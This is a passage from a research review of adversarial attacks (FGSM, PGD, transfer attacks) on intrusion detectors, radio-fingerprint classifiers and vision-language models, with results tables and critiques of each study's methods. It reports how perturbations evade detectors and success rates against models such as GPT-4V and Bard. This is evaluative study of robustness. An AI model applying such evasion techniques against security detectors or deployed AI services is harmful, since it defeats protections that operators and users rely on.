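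Zaro enforced more of the rules during the attack. In the main experiment, the attacker could change 42 of 82 features, and whole-number features stayed whole. The table gives the share of known intrusions that a convolutional network detected when its threshold was set to raise false alarms on 1% of harmless traffic.

| ε | Random signs | FGSM, from another network | PGD, from another network | PGD, own gradients |
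|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| 0.1 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 97.0% |
| 0.5 | 96.7% | 78.9% | 75.8% | 22.0% |

The random-sign control shows that at ε = 0.5 most of the damage comes from the direction of the change rather than its size. Repeating the step adds little when both attacks use the other network's gradients, and the three-point difference is well within the variation between runs. Using the detector's own gradients matters far more than repeating the step, but Zaro didn't run FGSM with them, so how much a single step could achieve that way is unknown.

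Even with these limits, 74% to 93% of the perturbed flows broke a formula such as bytes per second = bytes / duration. Zaro therefore repeated the experiment, recalculating the dependent features after every step. Under an attack that changes one feature at a time and queries the detector's score, detection at ε = 0.5 was 20.7% with the recalculation and 18.7% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. So this attack didn't depend on breaking the formulas, although a flow that satisfies them may still not match any real sequence of packets.

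High accuracy under attack also does not show that a classifier can detect new kinds of intrusion. The same network detected at least 90.9% of known intrusions under every attack up to ε = 0.2, but it detected on average only 25.8% of intrusions from a family that Zaro had left out of its training data.

Soltani, Nejadshamsi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, also limited FGSM to changeable features. On NSL-KDD, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of a small neural network fell only from 78.90 to 78.78. They don't state ε, so the attack may have been weak. Another classifier's score rose from 77.05 to 83.58 under attack, which suggests that the clean and attacked test sets contain different mixtures of traffic.

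elShehaby and Matrawy (2026), in *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, tested about 2,200 configurations with FGSM and two repeated attacks. A network with one hidden layer, 30 features and ReLU units kept the average success rate below 30% at ε = 0.5, while deeper, adversarially trained ReLU networks with all 123 features exceeded 50%. Fewer features should help, since the gain from a sign step grows with their number. But elShehaby and Matrawy attribute the advantage of ReLU to gradient masking, so the simple network still needs a test with an attack that doesn't follow gradients.

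### Radio fingerprints

Small manufacturing differences between radio transmitters distort their signals slightly, and a classifier can use these distortions to identify a device. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked classifiers trained to identify ten LoRa devices, which are low-power radios for sensors and similar equipment. With a perturbation 54 dB weaker than the signal, FGSM made a convolutional network misidentify 87.2% of packets and PGD 96.2%, while random noise of the same power had almost no effect.

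A ratio of −54 dB means the perturbation has 1/250,000 of the signal's power. For a sign step, this makes ε about 0.2% of the signal's typical (root-mean-square) value. An ε of 8/255 on an image with a typical pixel value of 0.5 is about −24 dB, which is a thousand times as much relative power. The comparison between FGSM and PGD holds power equal, and therefore ℓ2 size, but not ℓ∞ size.

Ma and colleagues added the perturbation digitally to the processed spectrogram, not to the radio wave. They call FGSM and PGD impractical over the air because both need a new perturbation for each packet. A single perturbation reused for every packet avoids this problem. In their hardest test, where the attacker had different devices and a different network, this reused perturbation, also added digitally, caused 81.7% of packets to be misidentified.

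### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and returns a text answer. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* attacked two older open models, LLaVA-1.5-13B from 2023 and Llama 3.2 Vision from 2024, with PGD but not FGSM. The table gives accuracy on 500 questions about photographs.

| Model | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 | 128/255 | 255/255 |
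|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 87.4% | 80.4% | 79.0% | 76.8% | 67.4% | 51.4% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | 42.8% | 36.2% | 33.0% | 36.2% | 37.4% | 31.4% |

These figures probably overstate robustness. At ε = 128/255, just above the hard limit of 0.5, an attacker can erase the picture, so the model can answer only the questions that don't require seeing it. LLaVA's 67.4% looks too high for a model working without the picture, so the attack, which took at most 30 steps, was probably too weak. The scoring was also generous, because an answer counted as correct if it contained a human's answer or was part of one.

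The paper concludes that Llama is the more robust model because it lost fewer percentage points at large ε. But Llama's clean score is far below the 75.2% that Meta reports, which suggests a fault in the setup. At ε = 8/255, Llama also lost 23% of its correct answers, while LLaVA lost 10%.

In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), the choice of model affected attack success more than ε did. Attacks that aimed for a particular wrong output succeeded more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at the larger values of ε, but only about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision at every value.

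### Digital copies, sensors and working services

These ten studies support claims of three different strengths:

- **A digital copy of the input.** All nine studies from 2025 and 2026 stop here. The driving study comes closest to going further, since its frames come from a moving car, but the perturbation never passes through the camera.
- **A sensor.** Only Kurakin and colleagues' 2016 experiment measures how often the attack survives one.
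- **A working service.** None of the ten measures this. Kurakin and colleagues did show that printed images could fool a phone app with a different network, but this was a demonstration with a few pictures and no success rate.

Evidence about working services comes from transfer attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* reports that in 2023 adversarial images succeeded 22% of the time against Google's Bard, 45% against GPT-4V and 86% against Baidu's ERNIE Bot. For intrusion detection, elShehaby and Matrawy cite a 2022 position paper, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, which found no concrete evidence that a real attacker had ever used gradients to evade a detector. Outsiders usually can't query intrusion detection systems or read their weights, and elShehaby and Matrawy consider simple changes made without any model a more realistic threat.
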